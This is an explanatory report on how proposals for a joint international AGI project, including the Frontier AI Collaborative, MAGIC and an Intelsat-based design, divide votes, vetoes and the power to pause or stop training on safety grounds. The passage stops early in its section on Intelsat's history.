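# How proposals for a joint international AGI project divide votes, vetoes and safety authority

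## What a joint AGI project has to decide, and how voting rules settle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. American and Chinese companies lead the attempt to build it. Since 2023, several researchers and policy groups have proposed that governments build it together instead, through a joint project. A joint project is a single organization that trains advanced AI itself and answers to several states. The proposals include the Frontier AI Collaborative and MAGIC (2023), CERN for AI, the bridge-power partnership and Open Global Investment (all 2025), and Intelsat for AGI (2026).

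The case for acting internationally starts from harm that crosses borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, reason that a state may not be able to protect itself by regulating its own companies when someone abroad can use a model to invent dangerous chemicals or write code that attacks infrastructure. They add that states which expect a large geopolitical advantage from AI have a motive to regulate it weakly. Building the technology jointly might weaken that motive, by giving governments a reason to join a common regime, but they call this idea speculative. In their chart of functions and goals they rate "develop frontier AI" no higher than "maybe" for any goal. (They write about "advanced AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose systems, which is a looser category than AGI.)

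Their scheme also helps distinguish a joint project from two kinds of international body that people often discuss alongside it. The first is an inspection agency. Ho and colleagues' version, which they compare to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write safety standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance, while companies continued to train the models. The second is a shared safety research program, which would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. It would depend on models built by others, and Ho and colleagues warn that it might struggle to get them. A joint project, unlike either of these bodies, decides whether a particular system is built.

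Labels such as "CERN for AI" can mislead. Ho and colleagues liken their safety research program to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, while other writers use the phrase for a laboratory that builds frontier models. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers and notes from a research group, observes that proposals for a joint project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. Someone then has to check that nobody is training a rival system elsewhere, so the project may also need its own inspector.

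No group of governments had set up a joint AGI project by early December 2026. The closest was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. The laboratory will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Other arrangements share only hardware. Loupia's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (2026) reports that Canadian researchers and start-ups have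 gained access to EU-funded supercomputers.

### The decisions

Whoever drafts the charter of a joint project has at least eight decisions to assign.

- Starting a training run. This commits money and chips, and it settles how large the next model will be. Not every run need go to a vote. One of Forethought's notes argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that does AI research, and for promoting helpful ones such as forecasting.
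- Pausing a run. Worrying test results can arrive halfway through, when the members' representatives are at home.
- Using a model internally. A model that speeds up the project's own research can help to build its successor before any outsider has seen it.
- Deploying it to outside users, such as member governments, companies or the public. (Deployment in the broad sense means putting a trained model to use anywhere, inside the project or outside it.)
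- Releasing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run it.
- Setting the values that developers train into the model: what it refuses to do, whose instructions come first, how it handles questions on which the members' own laws disagree.
- Admitting members. Newcomers gain access to the technology and dilute the votes of those already there.
- Amending the charter. A group that can amend it can rewrite the rules for the other seven decisions.

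Amendment rules matter more in a joint AGI project than in most international organizations. Forethought says the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government after a large enough jump in AI capability, and concludes that the founders should label its governing arrangements as interim. An interim charter needs a rule for replacing it, and the members who benefit most from the charter will have the least reason to replace it.

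The decisions also differ in how quickly they must be made and whether they can be undone. Votes on admitting members or amending the agreement can wait for a meeting of ministers, but a danger sign during training needs a faster response. Members can lift a pause the following week, but they have no way to recall model weights once outsiders have copied them.

A charter can therefore apply different rules to different decisions, as Forethought's main proposal does. Countries other than the United States would have meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions, and the United States would run the project day to day. Forethought expects this to make the plan more feasible and less likely to get slowed down by bureaucracy. Partners' influence then depends heavily on which decisions the charter treats as major and which as routine. If it treats internal use as routine, partners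 with a strong vote on public deployment may get to vote only after the use they cared about most has already happened.

### Votes, majorities and vetoes

Suppose four states set up a project with weighted voting, where each state receives votes in proportion to the money it puts in. State A pays half the budget and holds 50 votes, B and C hold 20 each, and D holds 10. The arithmetic below applies to any organization with the same shares.

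A simple majority requires more than half of all votes, which here means at least 51. A has 50, so it can't pass anything alone, but it can with any one partner, since even D brings the total to 60. B, C and D together also hold 50, so they can't pass anything without A. This gives A a veto, the power of one member to stop a decision alone, although the charter doesn't explicitly grant one. B, C and D can stop A only by acting together as a blocking minority, a group just large enough to keep a decision from reaching its threshold.

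If the threshold rises to two-thirds, which is a supermajority (any required share above one half), a decision needs 67 votes. A and D have only 60 together, so A needs B or C. B and C, with 40 votes between them, can now block a decision without D's help.

| Group | Votes | Can pass at more than half | Can block at more than half | Can pass at two-thirds | Can block at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
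| A alone | 50 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and D | 60 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B, or A and C | 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | 40 | No | No | No | Yes |
| B and D, or C and D | 30 | No | No | No | No |
| B, C and D | 50 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A state's influence depends on the voting threshold as well as its share of the votes. At two-thirds, D's ten votes can never turn a defeat into a win, yet D still pays a tenth of the budget. One measure of influence, the Banzhaf index, lists every group of states that can pass a decision and counts the members whose departure would make the group lose. At a simple majority there are ten such cases, seven for A and one each for B, C and D, so B's 20 votes give it no more power than D's 10. At two-thirds there are again ten, with six for A, two each for B and C, and none for D.

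A double majority is one way to give small members influence again. A decision must pass two counts, for example two-thirds of the votes and three of the four states. A and B can no longer pass a decision alone despite their 70 votes, because they are only two states, but D can now supply the third. Any two of B, C and D can block a decision. A keeps its veto, because the other three have only 50 votes between them. A is now decisive in four cases and each of the others in two.

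Small changes in shares matter a lot near a threshold. If B sold one vote to A, A would hold 51 and could decide every simple-majority vote by itself. Under a two-thirds rule, the same sale would change nothing. The exact wording of the rule matters too. If the founders had written "at least half" instead of "more than half", A could pass a decision alone with its original 50 votes, and B, C and D could together pass the opposite one.

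If a decision needs at least a share *q* of all votes, any member with a share greater than 1 − *q* can block it. A two-thirds threshold therefore gives a veto to any member with more than a third of the votes. An 85 percent threshold gives one to any member with more than 15 percent, which would include B and C as well as A. High thresholds protect smaller members in this way but make every decision harder to take. A charter can also grant a veto explicitly, regardless of vote share, for example to the host country, a safety body, or the founding members (the states that set up the project and keep rights that later members lack).

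### Why a threshold has a direction

Every vote has a default outcome, which applies when neither side reaches the threshold. Suppose A and D want to begin a large training run, B and C think it is too dangerous, and the vote splits 60 to 40.

If the charter requires a two-thirds vote to start a run, A and D fall short and no training takes place. If it lets runs go ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop them, B and C fall short and training proceeds, though no state has changed its opinion. The same supermajority therefore favors caution or continuation depending on whether it is needed to start a run or to stop one. Under the second charter, B, C and D couldn't halt a run even by voting together. A and D couldn't either if they later became worried and B and C wanted to continue, so the run would go on with 60 percent of the votes against it.

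A promise of "two-thirds votes on major decisions" leaves open whether two-thirds must vote to continue or to stop. Releasing model weights is a simpler case. No later vote can undo a release, so all the protection has to come from the threshold for approving it.

Drafters who want caution at every stage could require two-thirds to start a run and only one-third to pause it. In the example, A alone could then call a pause, and so could B and C together. But a state could also use a pause to win a concession on contracts or membership, and if developers outside the project kept working, each delay would shrink the members' lead. Alternatively, the members could approve a run only up to a checkpoint, where training would end unless two-thirds voted to renew it, so stopping would not require a majority.

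Some stopping rules need no vote. In another note, Forethought proposes an international convention that would begin when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties. Forethought says it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work in practice. The parties would still have to argue over the thresholds beforehand, and whoever ran the tests would determine whether one had been crossed.

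The outcome also depends on how the rules treat members who don't vote. If the two-thirds threshold applies to all votes, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If it applies only to votes cast and B abstains, 80 votes remain, the threshold falls to 54, and A and D can pass a motion with their 60. When the threshold applies to all votes, a government that can't decide overnight on an emergency motion to stop a run has in effect voted to continue it.

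### Five questions for any proposal

Five questions show how a proposal divides power, and the voting rule answers only some of them.

1. Who votes? The voters may be states, shareholders or appointed experts, and their weights may follow money, population or simple equality. It also matters whether the weights move when contributions do.
2. Who can block? This covers vetoes that the text grants and those that arise from the shares.
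3. Who controls training? A council may approve each run, or it may approve a yearly budget and leave the runs to a director. In the second case the director holds most of the power over training, whatever the council's voting rule.
4. Who controls deployment? A full answer deals separately with internal use, outside users and the release of weights. It also says where the weights sit, since a government with the data center on its soil may be able to seize them regardless of any vote.
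5. Who can stop work on safety grounds? The person or body whose judgment that a system is too dangerous binds the project is its safety authority. A panel that only advises is not one.

The fifth question includes who bears the burden of proof. Developers may have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and wait for approval. Or the safety authority may have to show that the system is dangerous before it can intervene. When the evidence is thin, which is likely with a new kind of system, work stops under the first arrangement and continues under the second. Who can overrule the safety authority also matters. If a simple majority can, A needs the support of only one other state in the four-state example, and D's support is enough.

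## The Frontier AI Collaborative (2023): a public-private partnership with safety oversight placed in other bodies

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and companies that obtains advanced AI systems and gives its members access to them. It is one of four institutions that Ho and colleagues sketched in July 2023. The eleven authors included three researchers at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, along with academics from several universities. They were mapping options early in the debate and left open whether new or existing organizations should fill each role, so the proposal is less detailed than a charter. The Collaborative came before the other main proposals for a joint project, and Ho and colleagues assigned safety oversight to other bodies.

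### The four institutions

Ho and colleagues began with eight functions that governments might need to perform together. Four concern research and the spread of technology, including safety research and building frontier AI. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They then sorted the functions into institutions, grouping those that seemed to support one another.

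| Institution | What it would do | Existing bodies it resembles | Main difficulties its authors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, and build agreement among experts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Write safety standards, help states apply them, possibly check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Standards lag behind the technology; states may not join |
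| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute access to it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Dangerous technology may spread; poor countries may lack the means to use it |
| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse | CERN; the ITER fusion project | Companies may refuse access to models; researchers may leave the companies that need them |

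Like the IPCC, the Commission would only inform policy, without prescribing it. The Governance Organization is the closest of the four to a regulator, and its checks could range from self-reporting by states to inspections of large data centers.

### Two purposes, and two ways to get a model

The Collaborative's first purpose is to help people whom commercial AI serves badly. Ho and colleagues write that companies may build systems that lack the right languages or values for some societies, or charge too much. Companies may also withhold the deep access to their models that some socially valuable uses require, because a customer with that access could imitate the model. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programs, set fairer prices, and pay for the training and infrastructure that people need to use the systems.

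The second, more speculative purpose is geopolitical. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with strong AI might also make an arms race less dangerous, since falling behind a great power would matter less. Members could also use their systems defensively, for instance to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure or to check whether others complied with AI rules.

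These purposes require different technology. A slightly older model, adapted to local languages, might help health services or farming a lot, but a coalition that wants to affect the balance of power needs a model close to the frontier.

Ho and colleagues say the Collaborative could develop AI systems or acquire them. As a public-private partnership, it might buy access from leading AI companies or fund their work on suitable products. It would be fully a joint project only if it trained models itself, but the cost of training favors buying. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue. The computing cluster used for a run typically costs about ten times as much as the run itself.

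The organizations that Ho and colleagues cite as inspiration also differ in how much they control. Gavi pays for innovation and negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries, sometimes by promising to buy a product before it exists, but manufacturers still make the vaccines. A Collaborative modeled on Gavi would likewise be a customer of the AI companies. With the nuclear fuel bank, an international organization holds the dangerous material itself. The most ambitious precedent is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 but states never created. It would have had a worldwide monopoly over nuclear activities, and a Collaborative modeled on it would replace the AI companies.

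The participants Ho and colleagues mention are member states, development programs, AI companies, local businesses, nongovernmental organizations and the governments of countries that receive the technology, but they name no countries. They suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that accept a governance regime. Applied strictly, the first condition could exclude the leading military powers, and with them most of the companies the Collaborative would need.

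### Building in one institution, safety in others

The proposal assigns building AI, setting standards and technical safety research to different institutions. This separation is attractive for a joint project because a laboratory's managers, who have budgets to defend and members waiting for results, are poorly placed to judge whether their own model is too dangerous. An outside body could also hold the Collaborative and private companies to the same standard.

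Ho and colleagues don't make this argument, however. They separated the functions to describe them, and they say that other groupings might work better. They also expect the Collaborative to do its own safety research, and think that with more resources it could easily become a world-leading safety project. Their proposal therefore separates building only loosely from safety research, but more firmly from setting standards, since they never suggest that the Collaborative should write the rules.

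The proposal gives none of the other three institutions the power to stop the Collaborative. The Commission could publish a worrying assessment and the Safety Project a worrying result, but neither could order anyone to act. The Safety Project would depend on the companies for access to their models. The policy institute Chatham House notes that any CERN-like body studying frontier safety would depend on them for access to training data too.

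The Governance Organization comes closest to being a safety authority. Ho and colleagues define compliance monitoring to include issuing certificates and licenses, and their examples of safety protocols include risk assessments before training or deployment. If the Collaborative needed a license for each training run, the Governance Organization could stop a run by refusing one, but they never say that it would need one. They mostly discuss whether states comply, and the penalty they suggest is commercial. States could refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without aviation certification. A regulator in the host country might still halt a run under national law, but the other members might not trust one government to use that power fairly.

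The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. If states accept the Governance Organization's standards to get access to the Collaborative's technology, the Governance Organization depends on the Collaborative to attract members. Halting the Collaborative's work would then take away the benefit that some members joined for.

Ho and colleagues worry that safety researchers learn less when they work far from the people developing frontier systems. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (2023), Ho adds that the public sector's limited expertise in frontier AI could make it hard for standards to keep up. An independent safety authority would need its own technical staff and a right to inspect models during training, or it would depend on the Collaborative's account of its own work.

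### The missing decision rules

Ho and colleagues propose no voting weights, board or veto for the Collaborative. They don't say who could approve or pause a training run, or who would decide on deployment. They say members would need to understand how the risks affect the distribution of models and the movement of model weights, but not who would set restrictions on either. They criticize commercial systems for reflecting values that are wrong for some societies, but leave open who would choose the Collaborative's values.

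The only decision rule the paper discusses is for another institution, the Commission. In a footnote, it suggests that the Commission might write its main documents by consensus, as the IPCC does, with government representatives and scientists approving reports line by line. Consensus might suit a scientific report, but if it were required to stop a training run, a single government could hold up the decision.

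Belfield compares several voting rules for a different project, an American-led partnership with allies and companies. These include consensus and one vote per state, as in the IAEA's General Conference. Another rule gives every state some basic votes and more for the money it contributes, as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank do.

The choice among these rules matters a lot for the Collaborative. Suppose twelve states join, with three wealthy ones paying 90 percent of the budget and nine poorer ones paying the rest. The nine want copies of the model weights to adapt the model to their own languages, but the three think sharing the weights is too dangerous.

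- With one vote per state, the release passes by 9 to 3, which is enough even for a two-thirds majority.
- With votes purely in proportion to money, it fails by 90 to 10.
- If the charter distributes half the votes equally and half by contribution, the wealthy states hold 57.5 percent and the poorer ones 42.5 percent. The release fails, though the wealthy states are short of two-thirds and couldn't pass a measure of their own at that threshold.
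- Under consensus, any one of the twelve can block it.

The Collaborative's statement of purpose doesn't specify whether the countries it was founded to help would have full control over the model weights or almost no say.

Belfield doubts that formal votes would decide much in the American-led partnership, because they could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the other members, who could complain or leave. Allies with chip factories or cheap energy could credibly threaten to leave, but the poorest members of a Collaborative would have less to withdraw.

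The role of companies is equally unclear. Ho and colleagues want to use industry's existing technology and capacity, but they don't say whether companies would sit on a board or vote. A company could have great influence without a seat or a vote. If the Collaborative bought access to an existing model, the company would already have decided how to train it and could decline to sell the next one. The members' main protection would then be the contract, especially any clauses on safety tests, suspending access and who holds the weights.

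### Obstacles and criticism

Ho and colleagues treat the spread of dangerous capabilities as the most serious difficulty for a joint project. To meet either of its purposes, the Collaborative has to put advanced AI into many hands, and the same general-purpose model may help with both medicine and weapons. Outsiders might imitate a widely deployed model or steal its weights. Defensive uses add to the risk, because a system strong enough to protect against dangerous AI probably comes from a model that would itself be dangerous if misused. Ho and colleagues propose a clear mandate, tight control over weights and careful selection of members, but they say it is unclear whether the Collaborative could balance wide access against the risk of misuse.

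They also doubt that access alone would help poor countries much, because people need costly education, infrastructure and local businesses to put AI to use. They therefore question the Collaborative's competitiveness, meaning its value compared with other development programs. They don't discuss whether it could keep pace with private laboratories. This might not matter if the Collaborative bought its models, but if it trained its own and fell behind, its members might have nothing worth voting on.

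*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines the Collaborative's main purpose but doesn't criticize the Collaborative itself. One of its concerns is that benefit sharing may be redundant, because the market may spread AI's benefits quickly without help and people in most countries can already use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Ho and colleagues' points about price, language and deep access partly answer this concern, since a product can be available in a country and still serve it badly. But Dennis and colleagues also note that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. They recommend starting with digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, neither of which requires a joint laboratory.

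They also warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones into adopting policies against their interests. This risk applies directly to the plan to exchange access for compliance with AI rules. A fair charter would have to specify who can suspend a member's access, on what grounds, and how the member can appeal. Ho and colleagues do not address these questions, so a large funder might be able to cut off a small member over an unrelated dispute.

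Poorer members could also end up with seats but little influence. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, cites a "paradox of participation" in AI governance, in which organizers include countries of the Global South superficially, without the resources or reforms they would need to take part meaningfully. The review predicts that institutions for sharing AI's benefits will face this criticism. The Collaborative's spending on education and infrastructure would address some of the lack of resources, but not the distribution of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), however, expects international projects in general to face fewer doubts about legitimacy, especially if their members are democratically accountable and come from every region. Such membership helps less if the voting rule leaves most members without influence.

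Another objection, made in the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, is that a joint laboratory distracts from the more urgent task of creating a standards body with binding red lines. Ho and colleagues could reply that access to the Collaborative's technology might persuade states to join such a body. But they also list other inducements, including access to computing power and restrictions on imports, and if those are enough, the standards body can come first.

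Brundage, who co-wrote the paper, has since moved toward a more unified design. *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision* proposes merging the efforts of many companies and countries into a single civilian project. The project would first secure its chips and data centers, then work out how to make advanced AI safe, and only then scale up. Brundage argues that safety and security experts are now scattered across competing organizations, and that a project with a large lead could slow down when it needed to. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which cites Ho and colleagues' paper, also favors a single organization.

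This is a good argument for having safety researchers work alongside the people who build the models, but not for giving the project's managers the last word on whether to continue. Researchers can work inside a laboratory while an outside body keeps the power to stop the project. Brundage leaves open who would hold that power, listing how the project would make "big and small decisions" among the details still to settle. Brundage thinks the lack of a detailed plan is the biggest obstacle to support for such a project.

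## MAGIC (2023): a single laboratory with a monopoly and no stated voting rule

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in October 2023 in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. States would set it up by treaty, bring leading researchers together in one highly secure facility, and ban large training runs everywhere else. MAGIC would take frontier development away from companies, whereas the Frontier AI Collaborative might have bought its models from them.

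Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because they believe audits of finished models come too late, since a system might improve rapidly during training. They think somebody has to watch the training and be able to abort it, and that this requires all training to happen in one place. They note that AGI has no agreed definition and mention OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Their ban applies to computing power, so it doesn't depend on a definition.

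### The ban on outside training

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", the country where a run takes place would monitor it closely, audit it and require reports. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", states would prohibit runs by default. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should have to block runs at 10^24 FLOP, but they give no figure for the lower threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty for the ban, with an upper limit of 10^24 FLOP and a lower one of 10^21.

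These figures date from 2023, when Miotti's *Taking control* described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that builds on MAGIC, puts the growth in training compute at about 4.5 times a year. At that rate the largest runs grow about ninetyfold in three years, so the leading models of late 2026 probably exceed the limit by a factor of a hundred or more. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a starting cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any system had used at the time. Miotti's treaty bans possessing and using models above the limit as well as training them, so states that adopted it unchanged today would have to withdraw products that people already rely on.

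Better algorithms create the opposite problem. According to the 2026 essay, more efficient training roughly triples what developers can get from the same computing power each year. To stay equally strict, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and want MAGIC to lower the threshold over time. Each reduction would make more outside work illegal, so MAGIC would be deciding how far its own monopoly extends.

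The MAGIC proposal cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, as a precedent for a worldwide ban. Unlike MAGIC, that treaty has a voting rule for tightening its limits. If its parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind all of them, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others.

Member states would handle enforcement by ordering cloud companies to block oversized runs, verifying one another's compliance and tracking AI chips. They would also refuse to export chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before. A 2026 draft treaty, Intelsat for AGI, also limits training outside its project.

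### A safety rule with no named judge

MAGIC's mandate would be to build advanced AI as safely as possible, however long that took. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a sequence of steps.

1. Researchers start with the largest current models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and change the design to make a system's workings easier to interpret and its abilities easier to limit.
2. They first try to build a model that matches existing capabilities and is "provably safe".
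3. If they succeed, MAGIC slowly expands what its models can do.
4. If they can't prove safety, MAGIC stops building and waits for new evidence and breakthroughs before it restarts.

This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but Hausenloy and colleagues never say who decides whether a proof is good enough or who may order a restart.

The laboratory would face this question almost immediately because, as Miotti acknowledges in *Taking control*, AI experts don't know how to prove that such a system is safe. Suppose MAGIC's first model matches GPT-4 and passes every test for deception, but the researchers can explain only part of how it reaches its answers. A strict judge would halt the work, perhaps for years, while a lenient one would accept the tests as proof and approve a larger model, and both could claim to be following the rule.

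Later stages need similar judgments. MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific systems, extending work such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. It would move on to general-purpose systems once someone had judged its existing ones safe enough. Someone would also have to verify that results posed no safety risk before releasing them, and vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues have good reason for this caution, because a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could, if it leaked, make the largest models far more capable. But they don't assign any of these checks to a person or body, or describe a procedure for releasing results.

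The 2023 paper names no board or director for MAGIC and proposes no votes or vetoes. It promises "a mechanism" for distributing benefits equitably among members but doesn't choose a formula. Equal shares per country and equal shares per person could both be called equitable, but Singapore would receive as much as India under the first and far less under the second.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible, or the legislation and rules that states would need to enforce a ban on large AGI training runs. Both exclusions concern the ban on outsiders. They give no similar disclaimer about how members would govern the laboratory. They also describe MAGIC as one possible scenario, which other institutions could complement.

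### What Miotti's follow-up plans add

Miotti's two follow-up texts specify some of the authority that the MAGIC proposal left out. *Taking control* made recommendations for the United Kingdom's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the draft treaty would start negotiations on an international agency with much the same role as MAGIC.

| Decision | The original proposal | Miotti's follow-up texts |
|---|---|---|
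| Abort a training run | MAGIC has methods for aborting a run that shows dangerous capabilities | National and international regulators get a "kill switch" |
| Build more powerful systems | Allowed after proof of safety | "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" need compelling evidence of safety |
| End the moratorium | Not covered | The agency may lift it on compelling evidence |
| Change the thresholds | MAGIC lowers them over time | The agency adjusts them, and a yearly conference of states reviews them |
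| Share benefits | An unspecified mechanism | States negotiate measures in good faith |
| Count votes | No rule | No rule |

Requiring both researchers and world leaders to have compelling evidence seems to let either group block the other. But Miotti doesn't say which leaders would count. "World leaders" could mean the leaders of every member government, of a majority of them, or of only the United States and China.

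The draft treaty is clearer about the moratorium, but it lets an interested party decide when to end it. The treaty's agency would research highly powerful AI and also decide whether it had enough evidence to build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti probably didn't intend the moratorium to end for companies too, but the threshold applies to everyone, so lifting it would have that effect unless the agency kept a separate ban for companies.

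The treaty has no rule for what happens if the yearly conference of states wants one threshold and the agency sets another. It would enter into force after only two ratifications, so the conference might at first consist of two states with one vote each, and neither could outvote the other. States would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council. The Council's voting rule is known, but it gives a veto each to the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

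The kill switch is a set of arrangements for detecting an emergency, raising the alarm, and then halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Miotti wants regulators to run regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The examples all involve companies, and Miotti doesn't say whether regulators could also use the switch against MAGIC, which would train the most powerful systems.

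Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) would likewise allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory, but it suggests dividing these roles among several bodies. It suggests a council for the main political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a way to settle disputes. A laboratory that wanted to restart would then at least know which body to apply to. MAGIC, as Miotti describes it, would itself do the research, set the limits, certify national regulators and maintain the emergency system.

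### Why the monopoly raises the stakes

Members of an ordinary research organization can fund work elsewhere if they disagree with its decisions, but MAGIC's members would have given up that option. If the laboratory refused to develop a system that a member needed, nobody else could legally develop it. If it trained a model that a member considered dangerous, the member would be exposed to the danger and couldn't build a comparable model to defend itself. Either way, the member's only protection would be its say inside MAGIC, and the proposal doesn't specify how much say each member would have.

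A monopoly would also remove an outside check on safety claims. Today a company can test a rival's findings by training a similar model. Nobody outside MAGIC could legally train a model large enough to test its findings, and secrecy would keep most people from seeing the evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues want scientists to work in separate compartments on networks cut off from the internet. The scientists would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left.

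Miotti's treaty would have states protect whistleblowers, defined as people who report to the state where the dangerous work takes place or to a trusted international agency. If one of these scientists thinks MAGIC has restarted too early, that could mean reporting to the host government or to MAGIC itself.

The treaty still lets a member withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. But under the original proposal, the remaining members would then stop exporting AI chips to it, which would make leaving almost pointless for most countries. The United States would lose much less by leaving, and according to the 2026 essay, China's dependence on foreign chips should shrink as its own production grows. A credible threat to leave would give these two states something close to a veto, whatever the charter said about votes. Small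 members could not credibly make that threat, so they would lose the most from a charter with no voting rule.

The monopoly would make a long pause more realistic than it would be in a competitive market, which is a large advantage for safety. A company that pauses today may lose its lead to a competitor. If the ban held, MAGIC could wait years for a breakthrough without falling behind anyone. The plan leaves open who could call a pause or end it.

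### Conceded limits and outside criticism

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that broad membership conflicts with security. They want every country to be able to join, because the ban works better with more participants and because states that would otherwise be sidelined could influence how AI develops. But each additional nationality inside the facility adds a possible route for leaks. They propose broad participation in the ban but would restrict participation in the most advanced research through a selection process that weighs expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation.

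Many states would accept the ban without having any of their own scientists in the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues expect them to join anyway for the economic benefits and greater safety. That may be right, but these states would have to trust what others told them about the research. A vote would matter more to them than to states with people in the laboratory, though it would be less useful if they couldn't see the evidence behind the motion.

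The other compromise is the single site. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralizing safety research could make it inefficient, and that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. They also doubt that researchers need to move to one place, since much of the work can happen remotely. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. They don't mention that a second laboratory could also check the first one's safety results, which would restore part of the outside scrutiny that the monopoly removes. A network would also complicate a stop order, because one laboratory might halt while another disagreed and carried on.

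States' ability to enforce the ban is less certain than the proposal implies. Hausenloy and colleagues write that countries would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. The 2026 essay argues that developers can increasingly spread a large run across many machines and even several data centers, which makes it harder to detect. It also notes that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons program with about 40,000 people. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that MAGIC could protect its secrets. But the same example suggests that a government could hide a rival project from MAGIC. If members came to suspect one, they would have more to lose by pausing and would press the laboratory to restart.

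Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", but half of the plan is a binding limit, so the LessWrong objection that such a laboratory distracts from binding limits has little force here. Concentration of power is a more serious problem. The 2026 essay, which also argues that the most dangerous work belongs under international control, addresses this problem by separating the power to stop from the power to build. Under its proposal, an international organization would control most frontier computing power, and a parliament could dismiss the organization's executive. A sufficiently large minority of member states could impose a pause against the organization's wishes.

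The proposal also calls for states to hold remote off switches for the data centers. It suggests that about 30 percent of members might be enough to use them, though the threshold could be higher. The aim is to stop a majority from shielding a dangerous project while preventing a handful of states from abusing the switches. How well the threshold prevents abuse depends on the size of the membership. In an organization of 100 states, 30 would have to agree, but in one with ten, three could shut down the data centers. If a minority can pause the work, the organization also needs a separate rule for restarting it, or the same minority could renew the pause indefinitely.

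## Intelsat: how the satellite organization that later designs copy shared out its votes

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites, which carried telephone calls and television between continents. Governments founded it in 1964, and it became a private company in 2001. Unlike the Frontier AI Collaborative and MAGIC, Intelsat had exact voting rules, which *Intelsat for AGI* (2026) adapts for a joint AGI project.

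### Why the United States shared control

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had a large technological lead and enough money to build the satellite system alone. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to represent the country in a global system. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any international agreement existed.

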